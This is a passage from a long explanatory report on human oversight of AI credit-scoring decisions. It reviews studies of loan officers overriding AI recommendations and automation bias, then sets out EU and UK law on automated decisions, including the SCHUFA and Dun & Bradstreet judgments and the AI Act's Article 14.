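| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Approval came just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 |
| Approval came during the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |

The first five rows measure soft information. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation, which was now finished. Like Anna's hospital stay, this fact changes what the numbers mean, and the officer learned it by talking to the borrower.

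By contrast, when an officer happened to come from the borrower's home province, the officer's contribution fell by about one yuan for every 100 lent. The researchers attribute this to leniency, such as setting the interest rate too low. But personal connections aren't always harmful, since borrowers who came through a referral did slightly better than others. An officer can learn something about a borrower's character from a referral but very little from a shared province, which may still create sympathy.

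The company deliberately put pressure on its officers by showing everyone's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room. Officers who had fallen behind made less profitable decisions. Fatigue had smaller effects. Officers contributed less during the busiest hours, from 10 to 11 in the morning and from 4 to 5 in the afternoon, and around public holidays. Tiredness is hard to separate from lack of time here, but a manager would probably respond to both by giving officers fewer files per hour.

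The largest effect in the table is for borrowers who also had loans from other lenders. These cases are complicated, and the AI can combine far more data about them than a person can. The researchers interpret the result as distrust of algorithms, because the dashboard flagged these loans and officers should have deferred to the AI more. They may be right, but officers could also have trusted the AI and still handled complicated debts badly. Asking for documents the AI has already read is an even weaker sign of distrust, because a careful officer might ask for them anyway. That effect also stops being statistically significant when the researchers analyse all the features together.

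These effects are all small compared with the variation between loans. The officers' contribution had a standard deviation of 6.2 yuan per 100 lent, and none of the main analyses explained more than about 2.5% of the variation. A manager could use the table to design better working conditions, but not to predict whether a particular override will lose money.

#### When the company changed how it rated officers

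On 1 July 2024, the company began rating officers on the number of loans they approved and how many of their recent loans had defaulted, with equal weight on each. Before then it had no formal rating policy, and loan volume probably mattered most. After the change, a mention of family support in an officer's notes was associated with a gain of 0.79 yuan per 100 lent, up from 0.20. The loss linked to a shared home province fell from 1.57 to 0.31 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

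Other problems grew worse: the loss on borrowers with several lenders rose from 1.32 to 1.72, and the busiest hours, which had made no difference before, were now associated with a loss of 0.60. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who were held accountable for loan quality relied more on their own judgement, even where the AI was better, and found the work more tiring. This comparison of one half-year with the next had no control group. The company also separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time, so the new ratings may not explain all of the change.

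### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once it is clear what each team compared.

| Study | Lender | What the researchers compared | What could distort people's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Car-finance company | Software alone with underwriters alone | Commission, and bidding against other lenders |
| Costello and colleagues | Suppliers that sell on credit | A machine score with more or less discretion | The wish to win orders |
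| Chen and colleagues | Small-business lending company | An estimate for the AI alone with officers who saw its recommendation | Approval targets, and later default rates too |

A bank deciding whether to allow overrides needs to compare its system alone with the same system plus a person. The car-loan experiment did not make that comparison, so its 10.2% is not an estimate of what overrides cost. The result is still a reason not to let people assess complex files from scratch, since they may ignore or misjudge data that software handles well.

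Another part of the difference is that people added the most where they knew something the system did not. Chinese loan officers questioned each applicant for half an hour, and suppliers knew their customers from past business. The car-loan underwriters saw mostly the same application data as the software, plus an occasional remark by a dealer. The advantage of knowing more can disappear as systems get more data. Even by 2019, Costello and colleagues found no benefit from discretion for private firms with a social media account. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not last as AI improves. A system that can read a hospital letter or question an applicant would already remove part of the officers' advantage.

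None of these experiments took place in a bank's lending department. A bank with salaried underwriters and a narrow referral band might get better results than a company that displays approval counts on a wall screen. It might get worse results if its underwriters never speak to applicants.

### Too much trust and too little

Better systems may make people less attentive. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, uses a simple model in which checking takes effort and helps only when the AI is wrong. As the AI improves, people have less reason to check, so a person using a very good AI may do worse than an alert person using a weaker one. Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, each reviewing 44 CVs. According to the summary in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), recruiters who trusted a high-quality AI too much produced poorer results.

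This makes it even harder to override well. When the system's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, staff already need to be about twice as selective about what they override. If they also read less carefully because the system is usually right, *c* falls too.

The opposite bias is just as easy to find. Yang and colleagues review studies in which doctors, judges and supply-chain workers gave too little weight to an algorithm's advice, sometimes because they felt it threatened their authority. One officer at the Chinese lender told the researchers, "we have better judgement than the model". Chen and colleagues add that some officers may change recommendations mainly to show that the company still needs them.

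Explanations can make human decisions better or worse. They helped the evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* pick the right cases. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators at a large Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. But the review by Yang and colleagues includes an experiment in which people adjusted too far towards an AI's predictions, especially when the predictions came with explanations. An explanation probably helps when the reader has other facts to check it against, but otherwise it may only make the recommendation more persuasive.

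The same person can also be too trusting in one case and too distrustful in another. Züger and colleagues suggested that German staff who feared serious consequences for a wrong decision might stick to the system's recommendation. In China, officers seemed to rely on the AI less once their ratings depended on loan quality. Both reactions could be rational. Agreeing with the system is safer if a bank blames staff only for defaults that follow an override, but confident officers have more reason to follow their own judgement if the bank judges them on all their loans.

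#### Customers trust a person's involvement

Yang and colleagues ran an experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks. It tested advice to customers who could invest in personal loans, rather than the bank's own lending decisions. A machine-learning model produced advice on each loan, which bankers reviewed before making the final recommendation. The bankers changed the model's advice often enough to alter the overall mix of recommendations, but average quality did not fall.

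The researchers then approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made an initial choice and was then randomly assigned to receive the AI's advice, the advice that bankers had finalised with the AI's help, or that same advice labelled as coming from a banker alone. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, particularly for riskier investments, and made more money as a result. Knowing that the banker had used AI made no significant difference.

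Customers followed advice from a banker and an AI together no more than advice from a banker alone, which suggests they didn't think the combination gave better advice. A follow-up experiment online suggested that emotional trust in the source mattered instead. That trust helped customers in this case because the advice was worth following. But it would presumably also make them more willing to follow bad advice from a banker, or to accept a wrong refusal once they heard that a person had looked at it. A bank shouldn't take their acceptance as evidence that the person improved the decision.

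### Do people stop a biased system?

People might accept a lower profit if human oversight made decisions fairer. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an online experiment with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Germany and Italy to test whether it does. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Its design was artificial, but real money was at stake.

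The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each received a €4.30 loan, which was tripled, and decided how much to give back. They also did sums for five minutes as a stand-in for job performance. The researchers used these results to train models that predicted who would repay well or do many sums. The "generic" models could use gender and nationality, while the "fair" ones could not. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

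The professionals then looked at 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to lend to or hire. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had behaved. Some worked without AI, while others saw an AI recommendation with a grade for each characteristic. The researchers told those with the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

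| Condition | Professionals (in banking) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 (225) | People chose partly according to their own preferences, which served as the comparison |
| Fair AI | 474 (239) | Less gender bias, but no reduction in nationality bias |
| Discriminatory AI | 477 (241) | People followed it as often as the fair AI, and did not prevent its discrimination |

This finding weakens the case for relying on a person to filter out a biased model's mistakes. The professionals knew which characteristics the AI used, could see the grade it gave for being a woman or an Italian, and had full authority to choose the other applicant. They still followed its advice as often as others followed the fair AI's. In a real bank, where nobody labels a model as discriminatory, the bias would be harder to notice.

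The opposite failure occurred with the fair AI, whose recommendations reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. This may be because the professionals overrode the AI where they had a preference they cared about. Before the task, they had rated gender as the least important characteristic and nationality as somewhat more important, and those in each country tended to prefer their own nationals. Access to an AI made their choices neither more nor less responsive to their own preferences.

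The experiment leaves out much of what happens in a bank. Participants worked without colleagues or a compliance department, did not risk their careers, and never met an applicant. They also chose between two people, whereas an underwriter usually judges one application at a time. The fair models were also less accurate. In the lending task, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.5%, although the researchers measured this on a small data set without a separate test sample.

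Afterwards the researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with them. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, participants put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. A bank could address both problems by telling its underwriters in writing that they must not accept a recommendation that depends on gender or nationality. Removing the bias from the model would still be better, because this evidence suggests that staff can't be relied on to catch it.

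### How human judgement can add bias

Even a system that treats everyone alike can produce unfair results when people make exceptions. At the Chinese lender, some borrowers happened to get an officer from their own province. If the researchers are right that those officers were lenient, equally sound borrowers got different terms by luck. Anna's case raises the same problem, because her branch manager happened to know about her hospital stay.

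The direction of the bias also varies. The Joint Research Centre's generic models favoured men, but *Human–Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that human evaluators on a microlending platform favoured women. This bias came partly from preference and partly from beliefs about which group repays better. A bank that only checks whether its staff disadvantage women would miss a bias against men.

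Referrals can affect groups unequally even if no staff member is prejudiced. Banks often send a case to a person when the model's prediction is uncertain, and predictions tend to be less certain for people with short credit histories, such as young adults and recent immigrants. These groups therefore depend on human judgement more often than others.

Suppose that the system refers 10% of sound applicants in group A and 30% in group B. When it decides alone, it wrongly refuses 10% of sound applicants in either group. Underwriters, who see the harder cases, wrongly refuse 20%, again in either group. Overall,

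group A: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%

group B: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%.

Sound applicants in group B are more likely to be wrongly refused, although the underwriters treated both groups identically and the referral rule mentioned neither group. If the underwriters were biased and wrongly refused 30% of the sound group B applicants they saw, the group's wrongful refusal rate would rise to 16%.

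The same arithmetic can work in group B's favour. If underwriters wrongly refused only 5% of the sound applicants they saw, the rates would be 9.5% for group A and 8.5% for group B. Whether it is fair to send uncertain cases to people therefore depends on how well those people decide, and a bank can't assume that a referral helps the applicant.

Better information may reduce some of this bias. In Lu and Zhang's microloan experiment, giving evaluators both rich information and machine explanations also reduced gender bias, apparently because they thought harder about each case and reconsidered their first impressions. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also saw explanations, but they had only six facts about each applicant and could not ask anyone questions. An underwriter who can ask about two missed payments has more information to use than the applicant's nationality.

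## When human involvement in a decision counts as real

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were free to reject a discriminatory recommendation but followed it. Many bank employees have less freedom. Some only click a button to confirm the software's decision, and their employer may still call this human review. The label matters to customers because European and British law give them certain protections only when no person has a real part in the decision.

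Human involvement is meaningful only when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome.

### Authority, competence, information and time

Suppose Anna's application reaches a reviewer before the bank refuses her. Her score of 584 is too low because her card company doesn't report credit limits, and her two missed payments happened while she was in hospital.

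Without authority to overturn the decision, the reviewer could discover both facts and still have to send the refusal. An employee who can only ask a manager to reconsider has some influence, but the bank has to show that the manager really looks at the case.

Competence means knowing enough about lending and this system to recognise a mistake. The reviewer's screen might show that Anna uses 75% of her credit and that the field for her card limit is empty. Only a reviewer who knows that the model replaces a missing limit with the highest past balance would realise that the 75% may be wrong.

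The reviewer also needs information that could show that the system is wrong. A reviewer who sees only "584, refuse" has nothing to compare it with. Their agreement adds no second opinion, because they have less information about Anna than the model used.

The death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in the United States in 2018, shows why time matters. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had driven itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its operator to take over, 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator had the authority to take the wheel and presumably knew how to drive, but nobody can react that fast. The long uneventful stretch had also given the operator time to stop paying attention.

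When all four conditions are met, a reviewer can review a decision properly, but she can also just approve whatever the system recommends. A bank therefore also has to find out what its reviewers actually do.

### Hard cases

#### The clerk who confirms every refusal

A clerk who confirms 500 refusals in a row may be rubber-stamping them, or there may have been few mistakes to find. If 2% of refusals contain an error visible in the file, the chance of meeting none in 500 is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000, so the clerk almost certainly missed at least one. If only one refusal in 1,000 contains such an error, the chance is about 61%, and a careful clerk could easily have had nothing to correct.

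The confirmation rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but it isn't conclusive. The bank should check whether the clerk opens the files and whether anyone has told her what would justify a reversal. If her screen has only a "confirm" button, the bank needn't investigate further, because the system is making the decisions alone.

#### The reviewer with 400 cases a day

A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. That may be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether a blocked card payment went to a shop the customer uses every week, but not to read Anna's hospital letter, compare her card statement with the bureau file and write down a reason. The loan officers at the Chinese lender spent about 30 minutes with each applicant, which would allow at most 16 a day.

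If a proper review of a loan takes 12 minutes, one person can do 40 in an eight-hour day. For 400 cases a day, the bank would need ten reviewers, or it would have to accept that one reviewer leaves 360 cases without a proper review. The reviewer could also sort the cases first, spending 20 seconds on each. That would take about two and a quarter hours and leave time for 28 full reviews. Sorting is probably a better use of the day than spending 72 seconds on every case, but the bank couldn't honestly claim that a person had reviewed the other 372.

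#### The officer who loses a bonus

Some officers are allowed to override the system but can lose money by doing so. Suppose an officer receives a £300 bonus unless a loan she approved by override defaults. If an applicant has an 8% chance of default, approving him costs her £24 on average and earns her nothing. The same approval is profitable for the bank, which breaks even on a loan like Anna's at a 10% chance of default. An officer who thought only of her own pay would never override a refusal, however good the reason.

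The officer then has little real authority. Financial consequences don't always make an officer's involvement meaningless, since banks have good reason to discourage careless overrides. They do so when a bonus pushes the officer to agree with the system even when it is wrong. A bonus that also rewarded good approvals would be much less of a problem. If the override rate fell sharply as soon as the bank introduced the bonus, that would be fairly strong evidence that the officers had lost their discretion.

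#### The manager who designs the rule

The manager who set the cut-off at 600 affected far more customers than any underwriter, and may have thought about the cut-off for weeks. She had authority, competence and time. But she set it before Anna applied, so she had no information about Anna and could not have weighed the hospital stay. Her judgement is a reason to hold her responsible for the rule, but it doesn't count as human involvement in Anna's case.

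#### The lender that follows another company's score

In the last case, a bank employee makes the final decision on each loan but nearly always rejects the application when a credit agency's score is low. Even if all four conditions are in place, the employee may not use any of them. It is unclear whether the bank or the agency made the decision, a question that came before the EU's highest court.

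### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Article 22(2) makes an exception if automating such a decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

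The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted these rules in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the inputs and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions. After the data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, she went to court, and the German judges asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

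The CJEU started from the wording of Article 22(1), which has three conditions that must all hold.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but the Court read it broadly, partly because the preamble mentions that a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that the term could cover the calculation of a person's creditworthiness as a probability.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software evaluated personal data to predict behaviour, which the GDPR calls profiling, and the German court's question already described the scoring as automated.
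3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU held that such a score affects the person significantly.

It followed that SCHUFA made an automated decision when it produced the score, provided that lenders drew "strongly" on it.

The Court then checked this reading against the purpose of the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The lender might have that duty, but it generally couldn't explain the score to OQ because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never objects.

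The first condition is the most open to argument. In ordinary language, a score is something a lender uses to make a decision. A 2023 commentary on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog pointed out that the CJEU relied here on the German court's description of how lenders use scores. The CJEU had no evidence of its own on this, and it set no percentage above which reliance becomes strong.

This makes the rule awkward to apply. One lender may refuse nearly everyone with a low score, while another treats the same score as one fact among many. SCHUFA would be making an automated decision about the first lender's applicants but possibly not about the second's, even though it did the same thing for both. A high refusal rate also doesn't prove that a lender relied heavily on the score. A lender that carefully checked income and bank statements might still refuse 95% of low scorers because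 most of them couldn't afford the loan. To tell the difference, an investigator would have to look at what staff did with applicants whose score was poor but whose other facts were good.

Züger and colleagues took the ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated even when a person takes part in it. They are right about the practical effect, but the Court's reasoning was narrower. It classified the score as the decision and left open whether the lender's refusal was also one. A bank therefore can't stop an agency's score from counting as an automated decision just by having an employee sign the refusal letter. The employee has to be willing to depart from the score when the facts call for it.

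Regulators enforce Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million (Xinhua, 2026, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivate them if their ratings stayed low. The authority investigated after 171 French drivers complained, and concluded that a person should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has appealed, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). A bank that freezes accounts on a fraud model's output does something similar, although it may have a better claim to one of the article's exceptions if national law authorises automated fraud checks.

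In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The change would recast the right in Article 22 as a list of circumstances that permit automated decisions. It would also clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. A lender could then rely on the contract exception more confidently, even if it has underwriters who could make the decision. The present wording applies unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt the change.

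### The British definition

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, fully in force since 5 February 2026, inserted Articles 22A to 22D into the UK version. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

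The Act also generally allows British banks to automate significant decisions, whereas EU banks may do so only under an exception. A British bank must tell customers about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. With those safeguards in place, it could refuse Anna with no person involved. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

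Parliament did not define "meaningful". It gave ministers the power to specify, with its approval, cases that do or do not qualify. For now, the most detailed interpretation is draft guidance by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator at the time. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the person involved should:

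- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants reviewers to meet these criteria in every case. It rejects spot checks because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. If the reviewer with 400 files examined only 40 properly, the other 360 decisions would still be automated. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, and a person has to be involved before the decision takes effect. In one of the ICO's examples, a retail bank's system sets credit limits, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats those decisions as solely automated.

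A human resources manager who reviews a worker's attendance data before issuing a warning is meaningfully involved in the decision, even though an automated clock flagged the worker. The review counts whether or not the manager agrees with the flag. A clerk's review should also count if the clerk reads every file and finds nothing to change.

The draft is less clear about simple rules. The ICO doesn't regard a system as making a decision when it only applies a rule that a person has set, such as which types of payment card a shop accepts. A bank might argue that its cut-off is such a rule, because a manager chose 600. That argument should fail, because the system first has to evaluate Anna's data to produce her score of 584. A fixed rule against lending to anyone with a bankruptcy in the past year is harder to classify. It might fall outside the provisions because the software evaluates nothing.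 But it would be strange if a bank could avoid the safeguards by using a cruder rule, since that rule affects the applicant just as much as a low score would.

The guidance also sets no minimum time per case. A reviewer with 72 seconds per case might formally satisfy the list, although it is hard to see how anyone could consider all the relevant data that quickly. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published with the draft, notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

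Banks are still waiting for the final version of the guidance. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the British government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, the Commission still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The guidance will also feed into a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

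### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

While the GDPR protects the person affected by a decision, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the system and the companies that build and use it. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, but exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems whether or not a person makes the final decision, so a bank can't avoid it by adding an underwriter.

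Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the deployer (here, the bank using the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

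| Condition | UK draft guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Discretion to alter the decision | Authority, and the ability to disregard or reverse the output |
| Competence | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Competence and training, with awareness of automation bias |
| Information | Attention to the data behind the decision | Ability to interpret the output and notice anomalies |
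| Time | Review before the decision takes effect, with no minimum per case | No explicit requirement, though overseers must have "necessary support" |

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) criticise the Act in *Better together?* for how it divides these duties between providers and deployers, and for giving too little guidance on how organisations should arrange oversight or how long it should last. The division could easily cause trouble in a bank. A software company can build an excellent override screen that shows the reasons for each score, but the bank can then give one employee 400 cases a day, which leaves little time to read those reasons.

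These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them through the digital omnibus on AI, and for credit scoring the new date is 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so some existing credit models could remain outside Article 14 for years. The postponement doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

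### Does mandatory oversight protect anyone?

All these laws depend on an argument that is rarely set out in full:

1. Automated systems make mistakes that harm people.
2. A person who oversees the system can notice those mistakes.
3. A person who notices a mistake will correct it.
4. Therefore, requiring human oversight protects people.

The first premise is plainly true. Any realistic cut-off refuses some people who would have repaid, and bad data adds more errors.

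The second is true only some of the time. An underwriter can notice a missing credit limit if the screen shows it, but can't see a pattern spread across thousands of applications by looking at any one file. A researcher writing in The Parliament Magazine described an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds of using it and an explanation of how it worked. If practice and explanations don't help, a short training course for reviewers may not either.

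The Joint Research Centre's experiment is mostly evidence against the third premise, because participants knew about the bias and still did not prevent it. Bonuses and managers' expectations can make people in a real bank even less willing to act.

Even when reviewers act on what they notice, they protect customers only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. Supporters of mandatory oversight tend to leave out this premise.

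Human oversight can work. The Parliament Magazine article also mentions child welfare experts in Britain who corrected an algorithm's erroneous advice. But the evidence undermines the assumption that customers are protected whenever a person oversees a decision, because the premises behind it hold in only some workplaces.

Corrêa and colleagues give two further reasons for oversight that don't depend on the number of errors. People can answer for a decision in a way software can't, and they can respond with empathy to someone's circumstances. In one of their examples, a teacher talks to a struggling student and finds out about an undiagnosed illness or trouble at home. A bank reviewer who read Anna's hospital letter could do something similar. But empathy takes at least as much time and information as finding errors does, so these reasons don't help a bank defend a 72-second review.

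### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing out that a person has the last word.

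Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people usually can't avoid by going elsewhere. Banks have competitors and lose money when a credit model accepts people who default, so they have reasons to fix some errors. They have much less reason to fix wrongful refusals, which rarely show up in their accounts. In lending, the objection therefore seems to apply mainly to wrongful refusals, where customers most need protection.

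When a bank fully automates a refusal, data protection law gives the applicant safeguards, including the right to have a person examine her file. Those safeguards don't apply if an employee is meaningfully involved in the decision. If a bank persuades a regulator that a cursory review is meaningful, the applicant can end up worse off than with no reviewer at all, because she loses the right to a further review by someone else. The definition of meaningful involvement therefore has to be demanding, so that banks don't benefit from adding reviewers who make no difference.

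Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm in the first place, and to show with evidence that its proposed oversight will work. He doesn't conclude that machines should decide alone, so the natural response to his objection is to test the overseers. Banks are well placed to do this because they handle so many similar cases.

#### Testing the reviewers

Before the EU adopted the AI Act, a researcher argued in The Parliament Magazine that the law should require randomised controlled trials of human oversight for high-risk systems. If a trial showed that people couldn't prevent a system's biases, the researcher said, the company should not use the system in that form. The final Act does not require these trials. Companies must design credit-scoring systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but they assess their own compliance.

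A bank could still test its reviewers voluntarily. It might give them files with known faults, randomly assigning half the reviewers 72 seconds per file and the other half 12 minutes. If the hurried reviewers found 15% of the faults and the others found 60%, the bank would know how much the extra time helped. It could test training courses and screen designs in the same way. The test would also need files without faults, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every file would get a perfect score.

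People who know they are in a trial may try harder than usual, so the bank should also plant known errors in ordinary work. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that occasionally adds a fake weapon to an X-ray image. A bank could add invented applications to the review queue, each with a deliberate fault such as a missing credit limit. It would need a fair number of them to estimate the detection rate precisely. If reviewers caught 60% of 50 planted errors, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. With 200 planted errors, it would fall to about 7.

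Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the results will overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. Planted errors also can't show whether a reviewer would have thought to ask Anna about last spring, because an invented applicant has no hospital stay to discover.

Measuring corrections on real cases helps fill that gap. Suppose reviewers look at 1,000 automated refusals and reverse 10. A second team then takes 200 of the 990 refusals the reviewers confirmed, spends much longer on each, and decides that 10 of them (5%) were wrong. If the same error rate holds for all 990, the reviewers missed about 50 errors and caught only one in six. The estimate is rough, and the second team can also be mistaken, but the bank learns far more from it than from knowing that somebody reviewed every file.

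These tests answer the first half of Green's objection because they give the bank evidence of what people can do, rather than an assumption. They answer the second half only if the bank acts on a bad result, for example by giving reviewers more time or withdrawing the system. The bank could also stop claiming that people make these decisions and treat the decisions as automated, so that customers at least get the safeguards for automated decisions.

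## The customer's right to an explanation and a human review

A customer who has been refused may want the reasons, correction of wrong data, a new decision by a person, and redress (compensation or another remedy for the harm). A bank can grant any one of these without granting the others.

In Anna's case, the bank could tell her that it refused her a loan because of high card usage and two missed payments. After that explanation, the bank's figure for her card usage would still be wrong, and she would still not have the loan.

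The bank could instead enter her real credit limit. Suppose that lifts her score from 584 to 596. Her data is now correct, but her score is still below the cut-off of 600.

Or a reviewer could read the hospital's letter and approve the loan without explaining the first refusal or noticing the missing limit. Anna would get her £4,000, but the next lender to use the same bureau file may give her a lower score because of the same mistake.

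By then she may have borrowed elsewhere and paid £200 more in interest. The bank could pay her the £200 to settle her complaint without changing its records or its decision.

Reasons usually have to come first, because Anna can't dispute a 75% usage figure that she has never seen.

### What EU law gives a refused borrower

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, a customer can obtain human intervention and contest an automated refusal if the bank relied on a contract or her consent. The bank has to consider her case properly, but it may still refuse her. It normally has one month to respond, which it can extend by two months.

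Human intervention must come from the "controller", the company responsible for the data processing. This is a problem when a credit agency's score counts as the decision, as it can after the SCHUFA judgment, because only the agency can recheck the score and only the bank can grant the loan.

#### What an explanation must contain

The leading judgment on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but it cited trade secrets. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that it had not told CK enough, yet it still disclosed nothing more. The score it had sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which did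 not fit with the refusal.

CK went to court in Vienna to enforce the ruling. An expert there proposed that the agency disclose her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also list other scores from the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice set a different standard. The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. A formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The agency has to explain even if its model is complicated. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

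That could work well for Anna. If the bank tells her that she would have scored 596 with card usage of 30% instead of 75%, she will see at once that the 75% is wrong. But the bank could instead tell her that she would have passed if she had missed no payments, which is also true but gives her nothing to correct. The judgment does not specify which changes a company must describe. A bank that wants customers to find errors should give the main factors and the value it used for each.

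The Court also ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Austria had a law that generally denied customers access if it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law rules this out. CK therefore doesn't have to take the agency's word that something must stay secret. But the procedure is slow. The Court's judgment, in a dispute over €10 a month, came more than five years after the Austrian ruling.

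#### The Consumer Credit Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) goes further than the GDPR for consumer loans. Under Article 18, borrowers can request an explanation and a human review whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of their data. A lender can't avoid these duties by having an employee confirm the result, as it might under Article 22 of the GDPR.

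The borrower can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can also give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about a refusal without delay and explain how she can contest it and ask for a human assessment. Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require a different reviewer.

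Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. Because the law is a directive, borrowers' rights depend on each country's version, and the details may differ. For example, Muller criticised Germany's draft law in a slide presentation because it left the duty to explain credit decisions unspecified.

Anna's hospital letter is a hard case under the directive. Article 18 forbids lenders to use sensitive data, including health data, in the assessment. The rule protects borrowers from being penalised for an illness, but here it could exclude the best evidence in Anna's favour. She has the right to put her point of view, but it is unclear how a reviewer could consider it without using health data. A cautious bank might ask for evidence that doesn't mention her health, such as statements showing that she paid on time before and after last spring.

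The reviewer also can't approve Anna out of sympathy, because the directive allows a loan only if the assessment indicates that she is likely to repay.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

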